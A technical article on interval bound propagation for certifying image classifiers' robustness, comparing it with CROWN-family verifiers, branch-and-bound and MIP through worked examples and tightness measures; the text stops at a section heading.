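# Interval bound propagation as a certification tool: how tight its bounds are and when stronger verifiers add little

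## What a robustness certificate states and how it is measured

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network's answer stays the same when its input changes by a limited amount. It starts with a range for each input value and uses these to compute a range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. If the output ranges leave only one possible answer, the network gives that answer for every input in the starting ranges. The method is fast, but its ranges are often much wider than the true ones. When IBP finds no proof, the user therefore has to decide whether to stop there or run a slower, stronger verifier.

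Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. Many defences worked against the attacks they were designed for but failed against stronger ones. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason for using formal verification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A proof covers every attack within the allowed range, including ones not yet invented.

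### The property and the margins

A classifier f turns an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Let y be the correct class, and let the perturbation radius ε be the largest change allowed to each input coordinate. The network is robust at x if

f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every wrong class j and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε in each coordinate i.

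The permitted inputs x′ fill a box of side 2ε around x, called an ℓ∞ ball, in which all coordinates can change at once. Testing every point in the box is infeasible. A small colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so its box has 2^3072 corners, and the worst point need not be a corner.

Verifiers work with the margin m_j(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_j(x′), the score of the correct class y minus the score of another class j. A network is robust at x if the minimum of every margin over the box is positive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reduces the problem to the sign of one minimum, over the box and over the wrong classes. Finding this minimum exactly takes a lot of computation, but a verifier can prove robustness without it by finding a positive lower bound on the minimum margin for each wrong class. With ten classes, that means nine lower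 bounds per image.

A certificate of this kind holds for one network, one input and one radius. It does not cover a different image, a slightly larger change, or a rotation that moves the image out of the box.

### What attacks and failed proofs leave open

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the box, computes how the loss (the network's error measure) changes with each input coordinate, takes a step that increases the loss, moves any coordinate that has left its range back to the nearest edge, and repeats. A single x′ with a negative margin disproves robustness, and anybody can confirm it by running the network once.

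A PGD search that finds no such point doesn't prove that none exists, since PGD follows local slopes and can miss the worst region of the box. Gowal and colleagues show this with a handwritten "eight" at ε = 0.1. They ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still labelled the worst image found an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network labelled a "two".

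A failed proof does not show that an adversarial example exists. Suppose the true minimum margin is 0.4 and a verifier computes a lower bound of −0.2. The bound is valid and the network is robust, but the proof fails. The verifier could also compute −0.2 for a network whose true minimum is −0.1, which an adversary can fool. If no verifier has certified an input and no attack has broken it, its robustness is undecided.

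Over a test set, these facts put four figures in a fixed order:

IBP-certified accuracy ≤ complete-verifier certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

All four figures are shares of the same test inputs, for the same network and the same ε, and an input that the network misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure in each. The first inequality holds if the complete verifier runs on the inputs that IBP leaves unproved and IBP's successes are included in the verifier's total. If the verifier ran alone under a time limit, it could in principle miss an input that IBP proves robust. The second inequality holds because a valid proof can only succeed on a robust input, and the third because no attack can succeed on a robust input.

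In a hypothetical test, a network classifies 8,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and PGD finds adversarial examples for 1,000 of those, so attack accuracy is 70%. IBP certifies 5,500 images, or 55%, so a stronger verifier can raise certified accuracy by at most 15 percentage points. A complete verifier run on the remaining 1,500 images proves 900 robust, finds adversarial examples that PGD missed for 200, and runs out of time on 400. Certified accuracy rises to 64% and attack accuracy falls to 68%. The true robust accuracy is between these two figures.

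How authors treat timeouts affects the error they publish. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a weaker method, and counted any image still unresolved as an error. For small MNIST networks trained by a competing method, they report 3, 18 and 58 timeouts in 10,000 images at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the published error could be too high by at most 0.03, 0.18 and 0.58 percentage points. This is a careful way to report, and the possible excess is small here, but it can be much larger for larger networks. A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the name of the verifier and its time limit.

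### The verifiers, from cheapest to dearest

An incomplete verifier produces valid proofs but may fail to prove a true property, while a complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. Much of the difference in running time comes from the ReLU, which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If the bounds on its input are both positive or both negative, the ReLU is linear across the whole box. If the bounds straddle zero, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier has to approximate it or handle the two cases separately.

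- IBP keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as it moves through the layers. Gowal and colleagues put its cost at about two forward passes, that is, at running the network twice.
- Linear relaxation, as in the CROWN method, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes those lines backwards through the layers until the margin has a lower bound that is linear in the input. This preserves the dependencies between neurons, which IBP discards, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the resulting bounds as much tighter.
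- Optimised linear relaxation uses a freedom in that construction: the lower line of an unstable ReLU may have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the bound remains valid. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the final bound, so it needs many passes where CROWN needs one.
- Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several ReLUs jointly and exclude combinations of values that unit-by-unit lines let through, while semidefinite relaxations replace the exact problem by a convex one over a matrix of products of neuron values. Both can tighten the bounds further, though Li and colleagues count semidefinite programming among the methods that scale poorly, because it makes little use of graphics processors.
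- Branch-and-bound splits the problem into smaller cases, for instance one with an unstable ReLU on and one with it off, or two halves of the input box, bounds each case by a cheaper method and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and hands the search to a general solver such as Gurobi.

Branch-and-bound and MIP are complete, while all the methods above them in the list are incomplete. In practice, people run several methods in sequence. Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence in α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. It first runs PGD to reject false properties, then computes linear bounds in one pass, then runs branch-and-bound until it either settles the property or reaches the time limit. If it reaches the time limit, the result is "inconclusive".

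Tighter methods are harder to scale to large networks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, found that complete methods and the tighter incomplete ones could handle only networks of the size used for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and that only looser methods could handle larger networks. The limit has since risen somewhat, and Kaulen and colleagues now run a complete verifier on networks for images with four times as many pixels.

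### Why exact verification has no guaranteed running time

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, their claim concerns the search for an input that meets given linear conditions and whose output meets others, which includes the search for an adversarial example. A candidate is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Proving robustness means showing that there is no adversarial example. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that one witness is enough for an "unsafe" verdict, while a "safe" verdict needs an inequality that holds at every point of the box.

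Katz and colleagues argue that verification is hard by turning a logical formula into a network. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1, so a single ReLU can represent an "or" of three terms. An input that makes every such expression equal 1 solves the formula, so a fast verifier could also solve these formulas quickly, which is a famously hard problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof, including the unproved assumption that a solution always has a short description. They repaired it and showed that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

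The obvious exact method solves a linear problem for each on/off pattern of the ReLUs, of which there are 2ⁿ for n units. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies a related method, which enumerates the regions of input space on which the network is linear. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer can have about n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. The paper shows that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of solving logical formulas, no algorithm does essentially better than this enumeration in the worst case. Soltanalian tested whether the hardness depends on finely tuned weights that real networks would never have. He added small random noise to every weight of a worst-case network, and the hardness persisted. He does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify.

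The size of a network is a poor guide to how long an exact answer will take, so every practical complete verifier runs under a time limit. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases would have been infeasible, but their solver splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and it could disregard most of them. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats this method as a form of branch-and-bound. Sälzer and Lange prove that the verification problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. By the same reasoning, only the unstable ReLUs matter. If the bounds leave k of them, at most 2ᵏ linear problems remain, which is 1,024 for ten unstable ReLUs and about a trillion for forty.

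### The usual test settings

Most published figures come from three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Each has 10,000 test images, so one percentage point is 100 images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but image files store them in 256 levels, so researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255. An ε of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two levels, which is hard to see, while an ε of 0.3 on MNIST allows a change of almost a third of the range from black to white. The last two columns give the network with the highest certified accuracy, by complete verification, in the comparison tables of Kaulen and colleagues, which include results from earlier papers.

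| Dataset | Input coordinates | ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust and would reach about 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, so results near those levels are worthless. The figures in the table are also somewhat inflated, because researchers in this field commonly tune training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images, the results were generally worse. Tuning on the test images does not invalidate any individual certificate, but it makes the averages a poor guide to certified accuracy on new images.

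The network is nearly always CNN7, which has five convolutional layers, a layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. Gowal and colleagues used the same layer sequence for their largest standard model, which has about 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) traces the current version to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), which added batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's values that helps training. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear step, so it doesn't make verification harder.

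The gap between a network's IBP-certified accuracy and its true robust accuracy depends heavily on training. Even among networks trained with IBP, Gowal and colleagues measured gains from exact verification of between 0.05 and 5.9 percentage points. IBP needs about as much computation as classifying the test set twice, whereas complete verification of one set of CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,585 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

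## Computing interval bounds and seeing what they lose

### The rule for each kind of layer

A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which compute z = Wx + b from the values x of the layer before, with layers of ReLUs. IBP needs one rule for each. It describes a box by a centre μ and a radius r, where r_i is half the width of the range in coordinate i. At the input, μ is the image and every r_i equals ε. Gowal and colleagues give the rule for an affine layer as

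new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because a negative weight flips a range without narrowing it. If x lies in [1, 3], then −2x lies in [−6, −2], and the radius has doubled from 1 to 2. For any single neuron the resulting range is exact, because one corner of the input box pushes every term of the sum to its maximum at once and the opposite corner pushes every term to its minimum.

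A ReLU maps the range [ℓ, u] to [max(0, ℓ), max(0, u)]. Its output never decreases as its input increases, so the endpoints of the input range give the endpoints of the output range. The same rule works for other increasing functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Convolutions are affine layers with shared weights, so the affine rule covers them.

The affine rule takes two matrix multiplications, one by W for the centres and one by |W| for the radii, where an ordinary forward pass takes one. The ReLU rule and the conversion between end points and centres add little computation, so the whole calculation takes about as much as two forward passes. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) counts four network evaluations instead, because it computes the same bounds by working with the lower and upper end points directly, and each end point needs one product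 with the positive weights and another with the negative weights.

These formulas assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each product, so a margin bound very close to zero could have the wrong sign. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, moved their computations from Python to a C++ library that controls rounding errors, so that the bounds hold strictly.

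### Merging the last layer with the margin

Subtracting the output scores before bounding them can give a tighter bound on the margin than taking the lowest possible score of the correct class and subtracting the highest possible score of the other class. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron h with range [0, 2], and the scores are f_y = 3h + 1 for the correct class and f_j = 2h for the other. Bounding them separately shows that f_y is at least 1 and f_j is at most 4, so the margin is at least −3. But f_y is lowest when h = 0 and f_j is highest when h = 2, and h cannot take both values at once. Subtracting first gives a margin of h + 1, which is at least 1.

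Gowal and colleagues do this for every wrong class. Because the last layer is affine, the margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights w_y − w_j, and the ordinary affine rule bounds it. Suppose a hidden neuron of radius r has weight a in one score and b in the other. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, this neuron lowers the bound by (|a| + |b|)r, measured from the margin at the centre of the box. After merging, it lowers the bound by only |a − b|r. Merging therefore raises the lower bound by 2r times the smaller of |a| and |b| when the weights have the same sign, and leaves it unchanged when the signs differ.

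With ten classes, nine rows of weight differences replace ten rows of weights, so the amount of computation hardly changes. Anyone judging a failed IBP certificate should check that the software uses these differences, because no other available improvement takes less computation.

### One small network and several verifiers

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

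with the margin m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The network is robust on this box if h₁ + h₂ always stays below 2.5.

**IBP.** The input box has centre 0 and radius 1 in both coordinates. The absolute values in each row of weights add up to 2, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both get the range [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ have the range [0, 2]. Their sum is at most 4, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The proof fails because this lower bound is negative.

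**Linear relaxation.** Both ReLUs are unstable. Write z for the input of one of them. The straight line through the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) is z/2 + 1, and on the range [−2, 2] the ReLU never rises above it. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel. The margin is at least −0.5, which is better than −1.5 but still no proof.

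**Branch-and-bound** first splits on h₁. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further split. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. With the line still in place of h₂, the bound on h₁ + h₂ is 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The margin bound is therefore −0.5 again, and h₂ has to be split too. When h₂ = 0, the sum is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. When h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the sum is 2x₁ ≤ 2. These three cases cover the box and the margin is at least 0.5 in each, so the network is robust on the box. The bound is exact, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both hidden neurons equal 1 and the margin is 0.5.

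A MIP solver would reach the same answer. A multi-neuron relaxation could prove the property without splitting, since the two ReLU inputs satisfy |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 2 everywhere in the box and a ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input. A relaxation that handles each neuron separately cannot use this joint bound on the inputs.

### Two sources of looseness

IBP puts the maximum of h₁ + h₂ at 4, but the true maximum is 2. IBP's upper bound of 2 is correct for each neuron, but h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1. IBP doesn't track which inputs produce each value, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. We call the resulting looseness the dependency loss. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) also attributes IBP's loose bounds to omitting the dependencies between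 neurons.

Linear relaxation keeps both neurons as functions of x₁ and x₂, so it avoids the dependency loss here, but it introduces an error at each unstable ReLU. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs receive the input 1 and output 1, while the upper line z/2 + 1 gives 1.5, so the sum becomes 3 instead of 2. No lower line would work, because any straight line that lies on or above the ReLU at −2 and at 2 must also lie on or above z/2 + 1 between them. We call this error the relaxation loss, and every method that encloses unstable ReLUs one at a time has it.

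The relaxation loss for an unstable ReLU depends on its input range [ℓ, u]. The gap between the line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ℓu/(u − ℓ). This gap is 1 for the range [−2, 2] but less than 0.1 for [−0.1, 2], so relaxing a ReLU that is only just unstable loses little.

IBP also loses the relation between input and output at an unstable ReLU. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, plot the pairs of input z and output h that each method allows. IBP allows a full rectangle, so a ReLU with input −2 might output 2. For the input range [−2, 2], the rectangle has area 8. Two straight lines, one above the ReLU and one below, leave an area of 4. The triangle formed by the upper line and the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z has area 2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, note that verifiers based on linear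 programming use the triangle and get fairly tight bounds, but need more computation.

Splitting the ReLUs removes the relaxation loss but leaves the dependency loss, as the example shows when IBP computes the bounds within the cases:

| Method | Bound on h₁ + h₂ | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | −1.5 |
| IBP after splitting both ReLUs | 4 | −1.5 |
| IBP after cutting the range of x₂ into five equal strips | 2.4 | 0.1 |
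| Linear relaxation | 3 | −0.5 |
| Linear relaxation after splitting both ReLUs | 2 | 0.5 |

Even with both ReLUs on, IBP computes a maximum of 2 for each hidden neuron and adds the two maxima. A branch-and-bound verifier that splits ReLUs therefore needs a bounding method that tracks dependencies. Without one, it can split every ReLU and still have no proof. Splitting the input box works even with IBP, because x₂ hardly varies within a narrow strip and the two maxima occur at nearly the same input. Li and colleagues split the input box for control problems, which tend to have few inputs. The method is much less useful for images, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, judge that it cannot scale to inputs with as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image.

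### Why depth makes IBP looser

The dependency loss can occur even when every ReLU is stable. Suppose we add 3 to the input of each ReLU in the example, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3), and let the margin be 8.5 − h₁ − h₂. Both ReLU inputs now lie in [1, 5], so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ + 6, which is at most 8, so the true minimum margin is 0.5. IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately by 5, which gives a lower bound of 8.5 − 5 − 5 = −1.5, as before. Linear relaxation gives 0.5 because there are no unstable ReLUs to relax.

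The same holds for any network without unstable ReLUs. Such a network is a single affine function a·x + c over the whole box. A method that substitutes backwards through the layers multiplies the weight matrices together to get a and c exactly. It then finds the minimum by setting each input coordinate to the end of its range that gives the lower value. For a box of radius ε around an image x₀, that minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

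IBP takes absolute values at every layer instead of once at the end. For affine layers with matrices W₁, …, W_k and nothing between them, the radii are

exact: |W_k ⋯ W₁| r, IBP: |W_k| ⋯ |W₁| r.

Positive and negative paths from an input to an output can cancel in the exact product but not in IBP's. The network's tightness τ at that output is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. If no weight is negative, IBP is exact at any depth.

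In the example, the loss grows with depth. Applying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) twice doubles both inputs, so inputs in [−1, 1] end up in [−2, 2]. IBP doubles the radius at each of the two layers and gives [−4, 4]. After ten such layers, the true radius is 32 and IBP's is 1,024. Each layer turns a square into a diamond, IBP replaces the diamond with the larger upright square that encloses it, and the next layer starts from that larger square.

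Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. They encounter it when computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, and Krukowski and colleagues applied the analysis to neural networks. They consider layers that multiply their input by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. In n dimensions, each layer multiplies the radius of the IBP box by about 0.8√n, so after k layers the radius has grown by a factor of about (0.8√n)^k. But a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the smallest box around the true outputs grows by a factor of only about 0.8√n, however many layers there are. With five layers of 100 neurons each, IBP's box is about 4,000 times too wide.

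That calculation leaves out the ReLUs and assumes random weights, so it describes a deep network before training better than after. A ReLU that is off over the whole box outputs zero, so it adds no width to the next layer's bounds. Training can also change the weights so that fewer routes cancel, which is how some networks get nearly exact IBP bounds.

Krukowski and colleagues avoid the wrapping effect with affine arithmetic, which stores each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs and converts it to a range only at the end. They illustrate it with the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds their sum by [−5, 9]. Adding the expressions first leaves 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for the error of its linear approximation, so the expressions grow with the number of unstable ReLUs, and the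 running time depends on the input.

### How CROWN computes a linear bound

To bound the margin from below, CROWN substitutes backwards through the network. It replaces each unstable ReLU with the line below it if the ReLU's weight is positive, and with the line above it if the weight is negative.

Each line depends on the range [ℓ, u] of its neuron, so CROWN needs ranges for all the inner neurons first. It gets them by treating each inner neuron as an output and running the backward computation from there. This step takes most of the computation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that in a network of L layers with n neurons each, CROWN takes roughly Ln times as long as a forward pass. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu,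 Guo and colleagues, 2021), verifying a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network took more than 12 GB. The paper also describes linear bound propagation, a less demanding version that goes back only one layer and then inserts the linear bounds already computed for that layer. Its time and memory grow in proportion to the size of the network.

The range [ℓ, u] of an unstable ReLU determines the line above it, so only the slope α of the line below can be chosen. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. It chooses α for each neuron separately, and this can give a loose lower bound. For a ReLU with the range [−2, 3], CROWN picks α = 1, and the lower line falls to −2 at the left end, whereas IBP would use 0, the lowest value a ReLU can output.

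So CROWN can be looser than IBP, even though it takes far more computation. Zhang and colleagues found that it often certifies fewer inputs than IBP on networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues explain this by showing that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are horizontal, one at the neuron's lowest output and one at its highest. They prove that with suitable lines, CROWN is never looser than IBP. For example, a lower line with slope 0 stays inside IBP's rectangle instead of dropping below it as the line with slope 1 does. Both bounds are valid, so in practice a user can compute both for each margin and keep the larger.

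### Choosing better slopes with α-CROWN

Xu and colleagues developed α-CROWN for use inside branch-and-bound. To see what adjusting the slopes can gain, keep h₁ and h₂ as they were in the original example, add a third neuron h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 1), which is on over the whole box, and let the margin be 1.5 + h₁ + h₂ − h₃. IBP bounds it by 1.5 + 0 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. The weights of h₁ and h₂ are now positive, so the lower lines come into play. With the same slope α for both,

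1.5 + α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + 1) = 0.5 + (2α − 1)x₁ ≥ 0.5 − |2α − 1|.

At α = 0 or α = 1, the only slopes CROWN uses, the bound is −0.5. At α = ½ it is 0.5, which proves the property without a split.

α-CROWN can stop its gradient steps at any time, because every intermediate choice of slopes is valid. Le and colleagues put the cost at one full set of backward passes for each step. In the earlier example, with the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the method gains nothing, because both weights are negative and the bound uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope.

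With the ranges of the inner neurons held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can do better than such a program because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it can also adjust the slopes used to compute those ranges. This can narrow the ranges, which brings the lines closer to the ReLUs.

### Using the splits with β-CROWN

Each split in branch-and-bound adds a condition. In the example, deciding that h₂ is on adds x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. CROWN and α-CROWN use this to replace the ReLU with the identity, but they still compute bounds over the whole input box, including points that the condition rules out. If a later neuron has the input 2x₂ − x₁, its maximum over the box is 3, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. That point violates x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so 3 is a valid upper bound but higher than it needs to be.

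The method of Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN, adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. At every permitted point β(x₁ − x₂) is zero or positive, so adding it cannot push the expression below its true value, and the maximum of

2x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂)

over the whole box is still an upper bound for the permitted points. At β = 1 the expression is just x₂, and the bound falls from 3 to 1, which is exact. Each split has its own multiplier, and β-CROWN tunes the multipliers by gradient steps together with the slopes.

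The multipliers also help rule out combinations of splits that no input satisfies. Xu and colleagues showed that branch-and-bound with plain linear bounds can fail to settle a property even after splitting every ReLU, because it may compute a negative bound for an impossible combination and have no way to rule it out. They used a linear programming solver to detect these cases. In β-CROWN, raising the multipliers on contradictory conditions raises the margin bound, which removes many such cases without a solver. The best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions, and the computation runs in parallel on graphics processors. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these slopes and multipliers.

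### Combining both methods in CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, from Zhang and colleagues, takes the ranges of all inner neurons from IBP and computes a linear bound only for the margins. The forward part takes the usual two passes. The backward part starts from the few output classes instead of the thousands of inner neurons, and takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class. The method was designed to make training with bounds more stable, but it also works as a verifier that needs an intermediate amount of computation.

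In the original two-neuron example, CROWN-IBP gives −0.5, the same as CROWN, because IBP's ranges are exact up to the first ReLUs. In a deeper network the dependency loss returns, because CROWN-IBP uses IBP's ranges for the inner neurons. Suppose a neuron's true input range is [0, 2], so its ReLU changes nothing. If IBP widens the range to [−2, 4], CROWN-IBP treats the ReLU as unstable and bounds it with a line that lies up to 1.33 above it. Wide ranges make ReLUs unstable that would be stable under full CROWN, and they increase the relaxation loss of those that are unstable anyway.

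Exact solvers can start from the same loose bounds. According to *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, most studies that verify networks by mixed-integer programming (MIP) take their neuron bounds from IBP because it is simple. The answer is still exact, but each ReLU that appears unstable only because the bounds are loose adds a binary variable to the solver's search.

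## Measuring how loose the bounds are

Researchers use the words "loose" and "tight" for at least four different properties of IBP bounds:

- The certified-accuracy gap is the share of test inputs that a complete verifier proves robust and IBP does not.
- The margin gap is the true minimum margin minus IBP's lower bound on it, for one input and one wrong class.
- The output width is IBP's upper bound on an output minus its lower bound.
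- The tightness τ is the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. It is 1 if IBP is exact and close to 0 if the IBP box is far too wide.

A network can look tight by one of these measures and loose by another. Take the two-neuron network from the previous section. Over its input box, h₁ + h₂ ranges from 0 to 2, while IBP gives a range from 0 to 4. The four networks in this table differ only in the last layer:

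| Margin | True minimum | IBP bound | Margin gap | IBP width | τ | IBP proves it | Complete verifier proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 25 − 10h₁ − 10h₂ | 5 | −15 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 5 − h₁ − h₂ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 − h₁ − h₂ | −1 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | no | no |

The network in the second row is the first network with its last layer multiplied by 10, so both give the same answer to every input. The margin gap and the width are ten times as large, but τ is the same. In the third row, a larger constant raises the margin enough for IBP to succeed, even though its bounds are just as loose. The fourth network is not robust, so there is nothing to prove. A complete verifier adds a certificate only in the first two rows, although τ is 0.5 in all four.

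### Gaps in certified accuracy and in the margin

The certified-accuracy gap is the certified accuracy a user would gain by running the stronger verifier. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, Gowal and colleagues reduced the certified error at 2/255 from 55.88% to 49.98% by adding an exact solver. To measure the gap, a user has to run the stronger verifier on at least a sample of the inputs, even if the purpose is to decide whether it is worth running. The result also holds only for one ε and one time limit.

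The gap can be small even when the IBP bounds are loose. The network may have margins so large that loose bounds suffice, or so few robust inputs that there is little to prove, or the complete verifier may have run out of time. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained an MNIST network on PGD examples and measured an attack accuracy of 99.0% at ε = 0.1. Their verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved none of the first ten images robust. IBP almost certainly proved none of them either, so the measured gap is about zero while nearly every image remains undecided.

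The margin gap describes a single proof. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, split the worst-case margin into two terms, which gives

IBP's lower bound = margin at the centre of the output box − radius of the output box.

If all ReLUs are stable, the first term is the margin of the unperturbed image. An unstable ReLU shifts the centre a little. For example, it turns the range [−1, 3], with centre 1, into [0, 3], with centre 1.5. Müller and colleagues found few unstable ReLUs in networks trained for certification, so for these networks the margin of the unperturbed image approximates the first term well.

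The split explains why a loose bound is often enough to certify an image. Suppose the true radius of the margin is 1 and IBP computes a radius of 6. An image with a margin of 10 gets a lower bound of 4 instead of 9, but 4 is still positive, so IBP certifies the image. An image with a margin of 3 gets a bound of −3 although its true minimum is 2, so IBP fails to certify it. An image with a margin of 0.5 isn't robust. IBP misses only the robust images with margins between 1 and 6, so the certified-accuracy gap depends on how many test images fall in that range.

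The exact margin gap takes a lot of computation to find, because the verifier has to find the minimum itself and not just its sign. PGD gives an upper limit on the gap with little computation, because the true minimum cannot be higher than the margin at any point PGD finds in the box. If the lowest margin PGD finds is 0.8 and IBP's bound is 0.3, the margin gap is at most 0.5. A large difference may come from a loose IBP bound or a weak attack, and you can't tell which from the two figures alone.

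Margin gaps are in the units of the network's scores, which have no fixed scale. A gap of 2 may be negligible in one network but large enough to prevent certification in another, so comparing gaps between networks is useful only if the typical margins are known.

### The width of the output box

Some papers use "tightness" to mean only the output width. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* does this, and tracks the average width from layer to layer in a network with random weights. If each neuron has n inputs, a layer multiplies the average width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. The factor ½ comes from the ReLUs, which on average remove half the width. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way of drawing the starting weights, the multiplier is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. This growth makes IBP training unstable, which is a good reason to monitor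 the width during training.

The width of the bounds is a poor measure of looseness, because the true outputs may vary just as much. If the margin is 100x and x lies in [−1, 1], the output width is 200 and IBP is exact. A small width can also come from small weights. The same paper warns that training can reduce a penalty on the width by shrinking the network's outputs, without making any property easier to prove. It recommends batch normalisation in every layer partly because this keeps each layer's scale fixed.

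A width measured at one perturbation radius also does not apply at another. For a ReLU whose input range is centred at −1, an input radius of 1 gives the range [−2, 0] and an output width of zero, while a radius of 2 gives [−3, 1] and an output width of 1. Müller and colleagues prove that when negative centres are more common than positive ones, as they found in trained networks, the average output width of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the input width. Doubling ε then more than doubles the average output width.

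### Comparing the box with the true outputs

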